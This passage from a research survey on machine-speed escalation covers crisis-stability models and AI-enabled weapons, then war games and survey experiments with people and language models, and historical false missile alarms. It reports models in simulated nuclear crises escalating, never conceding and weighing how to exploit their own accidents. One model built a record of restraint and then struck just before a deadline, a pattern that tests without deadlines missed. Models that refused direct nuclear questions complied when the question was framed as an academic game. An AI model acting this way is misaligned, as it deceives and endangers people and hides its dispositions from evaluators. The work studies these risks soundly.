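Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). In his model, it depends on how much a country reduces its losses by striking first. If the enemy's missiles become easier to destroy and the loss from striking first falls to only 30, the critical risk falls to 0.3. Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put US missiles on fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles could do great damage if the United States fired first, but a surprise attack would destroy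 them. Both governments would therefore have more to gain by striking first, which would lower the critical risk on both sides. A swarm of attack drones parked in the open would have the same effect.

Schelling wanted to know whether the fear could feed on itself, as it seems to in the burglar story. His model in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attacks 0 and being attacked by surprise −0.5. Each player also has a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally. If that chance is 0.2 for both, both choose to wait, and their worries about each other do not add to the danger. If it rises above 0.5 for either of them, both attack at once, even if the other player would never have attacked irrationally. Calm players who know these figures therefore either wait or attack, without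 a gradual spiral of fear.

The spiral returns if the players are nervous, or if they rely on an imperfect warning system. Making such a system more sensitive means it misses fewer real attacks but raises more false alarms. A government that grows more worried makes its system more sensitive, and so becomes more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same. Schelling showed that these adjustments settle down only if the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1, which is the same kind of condition as Richardson's.

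Suppose each side starts with a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake and adds a fraction s of the other side's chance. If s is 0.5, both chances settle at 4 percent. If s is 0.9, they settle at 20 percent. If s is 0.97, they would reach 67 percent, which is above the critical risk of 60 percent, so even a calm government would strike before the chances rose that high. Software that automatically lowers its alarm threshold whenever a rival goes on alert could have a high s, and it could complete the series of adjustments in seconds.

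Schelling concluded from this that two similar rivals might both be safer with no warning systems at all, if they could enforce an agreement to go without them. He also concluded that a rich country might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because it would otherwise face a nervous enemy with poor radar.

### How a shorter decision time lets false alarms through

Critical risk also helps explain why a few minutes can matter so much. Suppose officials put the chance of an attack tonight at 2 percent. Their warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of quiet nights. In 10,000 such nights, 200 attacks would produce 198 alarms, and 9,800 quiet nights would produce 98. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 198 in 296, or about 67 percent, which is enough to justify a strike if the critical risk is 0.6.

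If a second, independent sensor of the same quality shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls back to 2 percent. A government with twenty minutes can wait for that sensor, but one with twenty seconds that follows the same rule strikes on the first alarm. About one time in three, it starts a war over a false alarm. Faster software helps only if it also speeds up the second check, and if both sensors use the same faulty software, that check adds very little information.

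### Swarms and the fear of a quick defeat

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer apply this reasoning to autonomous weapons. They imagine a severe crisis in which rival swarms of armed drones operate close together. The control software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed. The software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden turn by the other swarm. During the Cold War, people had time to double-check such alarms because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, but they would have no time to do so with swarms this close.

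Altmann and Sauer also argue that swarms make deliberate attacks more tempting, because they are cheap, risk no pilots and can overwhelm a defence from many directions. Like Scharre, they worry that drones able to threaten nuclear forces would make a crisis less stable. In their account, the escalation mechanism requires autonomous weapons on both sides.

This account is convincing on why nobody could intervene in time and how an exchange might start, but weaker on whether the exchange would grow. Altmann and Sauer say that a swarm might respond to a suspected attack by evading or counter-attacking. A swarm that only evades has a k of zero, and the incident ends there. The competition for speed that they describe pushes militaries to respond sooner, but not necessarily harder. The pressure to respond harder has to come from the fear of losing the swarm. That fear is greatest when the weapons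 are vulnerable and hard to replace, but cheap drones are easy to replace.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz is more concerned with what leaders do when they expect a fast war. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of his talk on his 2019 article "When Speed Kills", covers arms races, crises and wartime escalation. In *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Horowitz says that a country that fights at machine speed may lose sooner as well as win sooner.

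*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how this fear could spread to nuclear forces. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may doubt that it would have time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might adopt a policy of launching as soon as it receives a warning, or give field commanders advance permission to launch. In Ellsberg's terms, if machine-speed war raises the loss from absorbing the first blow from 100 to 150 while the loss from striking first stays at 60, the critical risk falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Leaders could adopt such policies merely because they believe the next war will be fast, even if no autonomous weapon has malfunctioned or fired.

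### Can automation steady a crisis?

Automation can also raise the critical risk. Horowitz thinks uncrewed submarines or aircraft that could stay out for months could help countries with few nuclear weapons keep a reliable means of retaliation, because they might be harder to catch in port or on a runway. If retaliation is so certain that striking first brings a loss of 95 instead of 60, the critical risk rises to 0.95. If striking first brings as great a loss as absorbing the first blow, leaders have no reason to go first even when they are certain of an attack. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they are killed can also wait when an alarm sounds. But if the system that guarantees retaliation launches without human approval, it can make a false alarm fatal, as in the first of Critch's flash wars.

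Horowitz also doubts that AI will soon expose the forces that retaliation now depends on. To destroy an enemy's mobile missile launchers, an attacker must track all of them at once, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they move. Finding submarines would take enormous numbers of quiet, long-lasting sensors, which would have trouble communicating underwater. The attacker would have to trust all this to work the first time, against an enemy trying to hide.

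Militaries have their own reasons for caution. They test equipment heavily and like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review commits the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear use. Horowitz accepts that Russia is a large exception, because President Putin has described an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, though how far along the weapon is remains disputed.

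Removing crews from danger could also calm a crisis. If a drone goes down and nobody dies, a government can more easily let the incident pass. A machine has no life to protect, so its programmers can program it to hold fire until a threat is confirmed, which is harder to ask of a frightened pilot. This would lower k. Altmann and Sauer reply that governments will use force more readily if their own soldiers are safe. Both effects may be real. There would then be more incidents, each with a weaker response, and the total danger would depend mostly on whether the product of the two sides' ratios stayed below 1.

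Horowitz expects users' trust in a technology to change over time. Early on, they tend to trust it more than it deserves and stop looking for errors. This period is the most dangerous. Later they may trust it too little, and eventually their expectations come closer to its real performance. Horowitz also argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take risks with AI in nuclear systems. If so, the countries with the smallest and most exposed arsenals have the strongest reason to automate early, when the software is least reliable.

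The case that automation adds stability is strongest for nuclear forces, whose designers want them to survive an attack and wait. It is weaker at a disputed border, where the weapons are within range of each other and no one has planned for them to wait. Automation could plausibly steady the nuclear balance while making small clashes more volatile.

### Physical limits on the speed of war

Software can respond in milliseconds, but most weapons take much longer to reach their targets. A ballistic missile takes 10 to 30 minutes, and bombers and cruise missiles can take several hours. A fleet travelling at 30 knots, or about 1,300 kilometres a day, needs three days to cover 4,000 kilometres. An unopposed armoured column averaging 20 kilometres an hour needs ten hours to advance 200 kilometres. This is why Scharre considered a flash war more plausible in cyberspace than between robots.

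Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with minor incidents on the lowest rungs and nuclear war at the top. Machine speed contributes to escalation differently on each rung.

| Rung | Time for one step | What machine speed can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, hacking back and jamming | Milliseconds to seconds | Complete many rounds before anyone notices |
| Fire between drones and air defences already in range | Seconds to minutes | Complete the first exchanges |
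| Missile strikes on bases in the region | Minutes | Launch the missiles, if commanders have delegated the decision |
| Nuclear missile attack | 10 to 30 minutes of flight | Launch the missiles, but only if a government has delegated that decision |
| Attack by bombers or cruise missiles | Up to several hours | Order the attack; people have time to check before it arrives |
| Movement of fleets and armies | Hours to days | Speed up planning, but hardly the movement itself |

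A missile's flight time gives the country under attack a chance to think, but it helps the attacker much less, because the attacker usually can't call the missile back. An automated system can wrongly launch a missile within milliseconds, even if the missile takes twenty minutes to land. Escalation can therefore happen at machine speed at any level where the weapons are loaded and in range and someone has delegated the decision to use them to a machine. Governments can control both conditions in peacetime by keeping some weapons out of range and leaving some decisions to people.

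Physical limits also make it hard for a flash war to continue at full speed. In the opening example, the side that fired first used up its 1,000 missiles in about a minute. More missiles would have to come by truck or ship, which would give leaders hours to decide whether to go on. The pause would come too late to prevent the initial damage, but any longer war would need human decisions.

A fast exchange at a low level of escalation can still affect a much higher level. Some countries run conventional and nuclear forces through the same command networks. If automated hacking spread into such a network, the victim might take it for preparation for a nuclear strike. Even if the next step took half an hour, frightened leaders would be deciding on it with damaged communications.

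### A model of economic drift

The model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) comes close to describing flash-economy drift, which has no individual attacks to count. In the model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of checking the result falls much less because checking takes human time. A growing share of tasks is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "runaway risk zone" and argue that each firm may still gain by using unchecked AI for them.

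Suppose, for example, that having a person check an AI agent's work costs $10 a job and catches every serious error. Without the check, one job in 100 does $2,000 of damage, an average of $20 a job. If the firm has to bear only 30 percent of this damage, skipping the check saves it $10 a job and costs it $6. The firm gains $4 a job, so skipping the check makes sense for its shareholders, but other people lose $14 a job. If the law made the firm bear more than half of the damage, the check would pay for itself. This is why Catalini and colleagues recommend stronger liability rules, along with public investment in ways to verify AI's work.

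The model also contains a feedback loop. Junior staff become experts partly by doing routine work, so a firm that automates that work will later have fewer people able to check the machines. Experienced staff also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. As people able to check become scarcer, firms skip more checks. The full loop would take years, considerably longer than Critch's flash economy, although firms could stop checking within weeks.

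In Schelling's model, a government can try to estimate whether the danger has passed 0.6. With drift, there is no single figure to watch. If a firm hands over to software 10 percent of its staff's remaining decisions each month, after a year the staff make only 28 percent of the decisions they used to, but no month stands out as the one in which they lost control. Each task has a point at which checking stops being worthwhile to the firm, but firms pass these points one task at a time, and their profits rise as they do.

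### Fitting the models to data

Richardson's model is the only one of these with a substantial history of statistical testing. He compared it with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in their spending as support. He also noted that other wars had not followed arms races. As Smith points out, spending can grow exponentially for reasons unrelated to a rival, such as pressure from a country's own arms industry, so the growth alone does not prove that the alliances were reacting to each other.

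Later researchers estimated the equations directly. Military spending by India and Pakistan from 1962 to 1997 fitted an action-reaction pattern fairly well, but the pattern seemed to break down afterwards, around the time both countries became nuclear powers. Smith reports that most reviews find little evidence of stable Richardson equations. Results often change with the choice of exchange rate or measure of arms, so a determined researcher can keep trying combinations until one agrees with the theory. Even if the equations fitted well, they would describe annual budgets and not the decision to go to war.

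The other models have less empirical support. Game theory papers on arms races tend to use historical cases to illustrate their models, not to test them. Faria and Martynyuk derive their delay limit but don't estimate it for any real rivalry. Altmann and Sauer argue by analogy with the Cold War and markets, and Horowitz considers it too early to make even a weak empirical claim about AI and nuclear stability. Catalini and colleagues present a theory that makes predictions, but they don't provide empirical estimates.

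To estimate k for automated weapons, researchers would need second-by-second records of how rival systems responded to each other, including the many encounters in which nothing happened. Militaries have good reasons to keep such records secret. Stock exchanges record their trades in comparable detail, so researchers have measured this kind of feedback in markets.

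## War games and survey experiments with people and language models

Whether a clash grows or fades depends partly on how hard each side chooses to hit back, the ratio called k in the exchange of blows. Researchers can't stage real crises to measure this, so they give people or language models a role in an imaginary one, change some detail for some of the players, and compare their choices. A flash war also requires that nobody can step in before the damage is done, but experimenters have studied this much less.

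### People in crisis games

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes an early RAND war game in which human players managed a future crisis in East Asia, with autonomous systems on both sides. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed how autonomous their forces were to show resolve. But this was a single game, with no slower version for comparison. Players decide in turns, so somebody running the game has to work out what the machines did between turns, and the escalation may partly reflect that person's assumptions. Wong and colleagues recommended playing more scenarios.

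*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, covers crisis simulations from early 2023, which the organisers designed as a randomised trial. They varied how far a rival great power had adopted AI, and this had no observable effect on the players' strategy. Players generally tried to combine several instruments of power. The result is mild evidence against Horowitz's worry that leaders who expect a machine-speed war will adopt more dangerous policies. It is only mild because learning that a rival uses a lot of AI is different from learning that the next war may be over in hours.

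*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the largest of the human games. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of "Our State", which was in a dispute with an equally strong "Other State" over a territory called Gray Region. The players included military officers, government officials and academics. They faced a mild crisis and a more severe one. Each team had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system, a weakness in its own, both or neither.

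Schneider and colleagues found that the vulnerable teams had no immediate incentive to strike first, contrary to what Schelling's and Ellsberg's reasoning would predict. The teams that could hack the enemy behaved most dangerously. They became overconfident, put nuclear forces on alert and planned aggressive attacks on the other side's arsenal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that in one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack. If the 115 teams were divided evenly among the conditions, each condition had about 29, so these percentages represent only three to six teams.

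The vulnerable teams also tended to give launch authority to lower-level commanders or automated systems, to make sure they could still retaliate. They had time to talk it over, and they chose to remove themselves from the launch decision because it made them feel safer. The game included no real software that could misread a radar signal, so it could not show what would have happened next.

More recent RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), addressed preparation. Participants faced a "robot insurgency", and their priorities included rapid analysis of AI and cyber incidents, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance. The exercises were not about escalation between rival states, so they do not measure how strongly either side would retaliate.

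### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated systems more than their reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject their advice even when it is good. Both affect whether a human in the loop is an effective check on the system.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each respondent saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the respondent could change the answer. The adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still going through it. The advisers were fictional,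 and the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so it was presumably right about half the time.

Respondents changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With only two possible answers, random advice contradicts a person's first choice about half the time, regardless of the person's skill. So if respondents switched only when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched in about 46 percent of disagreements.

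Respondents switched more often for a human adviser when the adviser was supposedly well tested, and more often for an algorithm when the testing was incomplete. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 19 percent for people with the least familiarity with AI, 29 percent for people with somewhat more, and 22 percent for the most familiar. This roughly fits Horowitz's expectation that new users go through a period of trusting a technology too much.

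Soldiers might behave differently, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets switched 14 percent of the time and the civilians 23 percent. By the same calculation as before, the cadets switched in about 28 percent of disagreements. The cadets also knew more about AI than the civilians and were less likely to believe it is more accurate than humans.

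Kahn and colleagues take this as some evidence that military education makes people better at judging when to trust, though they accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right when practising, against 52 percent for the civilians. Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers, so skill may explain part of the gap. The cadets were about 22 years old and had no enemy to fear, and identifying an aircraft has a correct answer, unlike deciding whether to escalate.

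### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might want an automatic retaliation system like the ones in Flash War v.1a for bargaining, since its rival can't hope that a leader will back down instead of launching. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether such a threat works. They asked 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 in 2024, and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024 to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In one version, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft, and keeps the final decision. In another, the threat is that AI systems will launch automatically. All participants also read a vaguer threat for comparison.

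In the first public sample, people put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated than when Putin decided, and the risk of a launch by mistake over 13 points higher. The automated threat also raised the share strongly opposed to defying Putin from 10.9 to 20 percent. For the second sample, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

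The MPs reacted less. They put the chance of nuclear use at practically the same level with Putin in charge (38.5 percent) as with a computer in charge (39.1 percent). They were slightly less willing to defy the automated threat, by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. They did not see a significantly greater risk of an accident.

This evidence suggests that a government that automated its arsenal to gain leverage would get little of it over the people making the decisions. The MPs' answer about accidents is more worrying, because Critch's story depends on such an accident. The experiment's design also made the threat unusually easy to believe. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas a real government might suspect a bluff.

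### Early war games between language models

Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the first widely cited test of language models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, and the researchers tested five models this way. The nations chose from actions ranging from diplomacy to nuclear strikes. The researchers scored each action by how escalatory it was and kept a running total.

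All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons, according to a brief on the study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The most escalatory and erratic model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses human ratings to steer a model towards preferred answers. One model is too few to show that the lack of this training was the reason. The escalation scores also depend on how many points the researchers assigned to each action, and the study had no human players for comparison.

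Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, added human players. They gave the same fictional US-China crisis to teams drawn from 214 national-security experts and to language models simulating such teams. The people and the models largely agreed at a high level. But the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected their choices considerably. The study used one scenario, which had no nuclear options.

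The models in both studies are long out of date, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. Later researchers still adopted much of the method.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other in 21 games. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

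At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. About three quarters of the games reached threats of an all-out nuclear strike, and three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves, and after 18 percent of those that involved actual use.

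Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of moves.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes how these results led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI. The 95 percent figure caused some confusion. An announcement from Payne's university, King's College London, applies it to nuclear threats (*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, 2026). Payne gives the same percentage both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use.

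Reporting the share of games with a nuclear strike also makes nuclear use look more common than reporting the share of moves would. The average game had about 16 turns, or 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 96 percent of games would contain at least one. A model that rarely chose a nuclear strike could therefore produce Payne's figure.

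The rules encouraged escalation as well. Whichever side acted more forcefully in a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and both sides could see this in the record of earlier turns. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to back down, or that they regarded any concession as ruinous to their reputation. But they may simply have avoided concessions because the rules made conceding a losing move.

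Another rule simulated accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted online, points out that accidents never made an action milder, that there were 46 of them in 21 games, and that the published totals include them as the models' own choices. This rule caused two of the three all-out wars, where GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

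The critique is right about the totals, but the accidents are still among the most useful parts of the design, because a flash war could begin with one. Some models considered exploiting their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that this gave it an opening, whereas a human officer might have hurried to explain the mistake.

The clearest difference was between games with and without a deadline. In the nine games without one, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game it played against another model. In the twelve with one, it won six of its eight games against other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. In one, it built a record of restraint over 18 turns, then launched its strikes just before time ran out. A safety test without a deadline would not have revealed this behavior. However, the deadlines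 were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the story around them.

Models in a different set of games behaved more cautiously. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes games in which escalation often stayed limited and nuclear strikes were confined to military purposes. These games usually ended in a stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid heavy damage, whereas every one of Payne's games produced a winner. The rules probably explain some of this difference, since rewarding territory turn by turn makes a draw unlikely.

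### How wording, country and language change the answers

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on a much larger scale, but with single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. They put each version to each model five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force.

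Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2, which almost never recommended a nuclear strike when answering single questions but used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. The two rates aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that test design can matter as much as the choice of model.

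The models also often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent and made nuclear threats more often than all but one other model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent, recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

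Changing the country had a larger effect than adding pressure. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear threats and strikes was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and the models sometimes referred to them. Telling a model that its country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was possible significantly raised the share for three of the eight models when the strike was a large strategic one, and only for DeepSeek when it was a tactical one. The largest increase was 8.3 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

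Even the language of the prompt can matter. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a contest over a fictional resource called oranium, in English or Japanese. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Only the model's own side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game at once, so the game tested whether a model would refuse an easy victory, not whether it would show restraint under threat of retaliation.

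A fixed menu of options may hide some of the models' caution. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. They mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. On arms control, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. In a real crisis, such conditions might give the parties a starting point for a settlement.

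### Why turns do not measure speed

None of these experiments isolates the effect of speed. Turns in Payne's games have an order but no set duration, so the models lost nothing by writing an average of roughly 1,200 words of reasoning per move. A deadline in these games is a limit on the number of turns. It shows what a player does when defeat is close, a situation a general could face even with a month to think. Schneider and colleagues wanted their players to deliberate, and Jensen and colleagues asked standalone questions.

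Horowitz and Kahn did limit people's time, but they treated the limit as one part of a task's difficulty, along with how much of the aircraft was hidden. They also put the harder pictures in the second half. People changed their answers somewhat more often on the harder pictures, but it is impossible to tell how much of this came from having 7 seconds instead of 10.

Most of the experiments measure willingness to escalate, but the risk also depends on speed, because a faster exchange contains more decisions. Suppose a system makes a disastrous choice 1 percent of the time, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent over 10 decisions and about 78 percent over 150, the number of replies in the five-minute exchange described earlier. A system that seems safe when it answers one question at a time may therefore be quite dangerous in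 a long, fast exchange.

A proper test of lost time would keep willingness constant and vary only the speed of events. Teams of officers could supervise identical automated air defences against an opponent run by software. A drone strays over the border, and both sides' defences begin to exchange fire under fixed rules. Replies come every 2 seconds for some teams, every 30 seconds for others, and every 5 minutes for the rest. After one minute, a second sensor reports that the drone was blown off course. By then there have been 30 replies in the fastest exchange, two in the middle one and none in the slowest.

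The researchers would also need a version in which the game freezes after every reply until the team gives an order, to show whether the team wants to stop when it has all the time it needs. If 80 percent of teams halt the exchange in the frozen game, but only 30 percent halt it in time at two-second intervals, speed accounts for the 50-point difference. Some teams in the faster game would have ordered a halt too late, and others might have panicked and chosen to fight on, so the researchers should also record late orders to tell the two groups apart.

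Before play begins, each team should decide how much authority to give its software. If teams that expect a fast exchange give it more, that would support Horowitz's argument that the mere expectation of speed is dangerous, and extend Schneider and colleagues' finding that vulnerable teams turn to automation.

Such an experiment is feasible, though detecting small effects would take many teams. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a fall from 80 to 50 percent in the share of teams that stop the exchange takes about 39 teams at each of two speeds. Schneider and colleagues recruited 115 teams, just about enough for three speeds. Detecting a fall from 80 to 65 percent would take nearly 140 teams at each speed. Writers in War on the Rocks have called for war games of this type, with controlled conditions, many repetitions and carefully calibrated AI players. Language models could run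 the automated forces cheaply, but people would have to supervise them, because the question is how quickly people can act.

### Where people and models agree and clash

Testing whether models are more warlike than people requires giving both the same scenario. Lamparth and colleagues did this and found that the models behaved broadly like people but were somewhat more aggressive. Comparisons across different studies can suggest the opposite. In one of Schneider's scenarios, up to 21 percent of human groups with a hacking advantage launched nuclear weapons, while the models in the study by Jensen and colleagues recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers. The scenarios have little in common, so this difference doesn't show that people are more dangerous.

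People and models both seem prone to overconfidence. Human teams took more risks when they believed they could disable the enemy's command system. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the danger of further escalation, and threatened an all-out nuclear strike in the same turn. Tabletop exercises that the RUSI article's author ran with people also led to the same conclusion as the models, that nuclear use is most plausible when a situation is critical but does not yet threaten a country's existence.

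The sharpest contrast between models and people is over concessions, and it comes from comparing the games with history. In October 1962, Moscow agreed to remove its missiles from Cuba, and Washington promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. No model made concessions like these in Payne's 21 games. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and that models reason about nuclear war without feeling any. But human players in a war game also have little to fear, because they know that nobody will die.

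The artificial setting also affects whether models answer at all. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Such experiments may therefore record choices that a model would decline to make if it treated the question as serious. A military might also remove these refusals before using a model, or add its own instructions and documents, and the resulting system could behave quite differently from the versions researchers have tested.

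Real commanders are harder still to study. They answer for the consequences, have trained with their staff for years, and may know the officer on the other side. None of this is true of a cadet earning course credit or a language model. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear use, so the most likely arrangement is a commander reading a model's recommendations. The experiments on automation bias pair a person with an adviser, but only to identify aircraft. The war games with language models involve escalation, but no person decides whether to accept what the model proposes. Jensen and colleagues list this interaction between people and models as a subject for future research.

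## What automated weapons, warning systems and cyber agents have done

Outside war games, officers have several times had only minutes to decide whether to trust a computer's output. The best-documented cases come from missile-warning centres, a warship and air-defence batteries. A detailed record of AI agents attacking computer networks has also existed since July 2026.

### False alarms of missile attack

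On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning centre, showed an attack by more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. A technician had put a training tape into the live computer, which automatically passed the warning to other command centres. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memo, encloses Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account to President Carter. Within 60 seconds, officers at two other headquarters saw that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars were working but had detected nothing. A conference of duty officers judged the alarm false in less than six minutes.

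Fighters had already taken off by then, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war. Commanders did not raise the alert level of any nuclear forces. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that fairly calm relations with Moscow helped, because they led some officers to doubt the warning from the beginning. In the earlier example of critical risk, officials who put the chance of an attack at 2 percent before an alarm had reason to think the alarm was 67 percent likely to be real. If they had started at 0.01 percent, that figure would have been only about 1 percent. The same fault is therefore much more dangerous in a crisis.

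According to UPI (2019), Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the "tremendous danger" of the error. Brown was less worried and told Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade.

About seven months later, a different fault caused three more alarms in ten days. A small computer at NORAD was supposed to send a string of zeros when there were no missiles to report, but it began inserting random 2s. According to Brown's memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), screens at two command posts showed thousands of missiles for six seconds on 28 May, and nobody acted. The alarm on 3 June lasted half an hour.

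The screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed 2 missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were doubtful. Six minutes after the first false display, its screen showed 2,020 missiles. At twelve minutes, the screen at the Pentagon's command centre, until then clear, also showed 200, and it soon listed 220 that had supposedly already landed. The duty officer called a conference and then raised its level, which led Pacific Command to launch an airborne command post. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected an attack. The conference closed after 32 minutes, and the bomber crews stood down a minute later.

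Pacific Command had no new evidence of missiles and was reacting to other officers' reactions. The response grew within a single military, on a small scale, as an exchange between two militaries might. Soviet commanders who noticed the launch could have raised their own alert, which would have given the Americans a real reason to worry.

After 3 June, engineers added an automatic check for the fault, but it missed the fault when it recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. This time NORAD dismissed the warning immediately, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown now called the situation very serious and was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

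In the best-known story from these years, a 3 a.m. phone call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of a huge attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm came in the early morning and Brown wrote that the 1979 alarm never reached the level of conference that includes the president.

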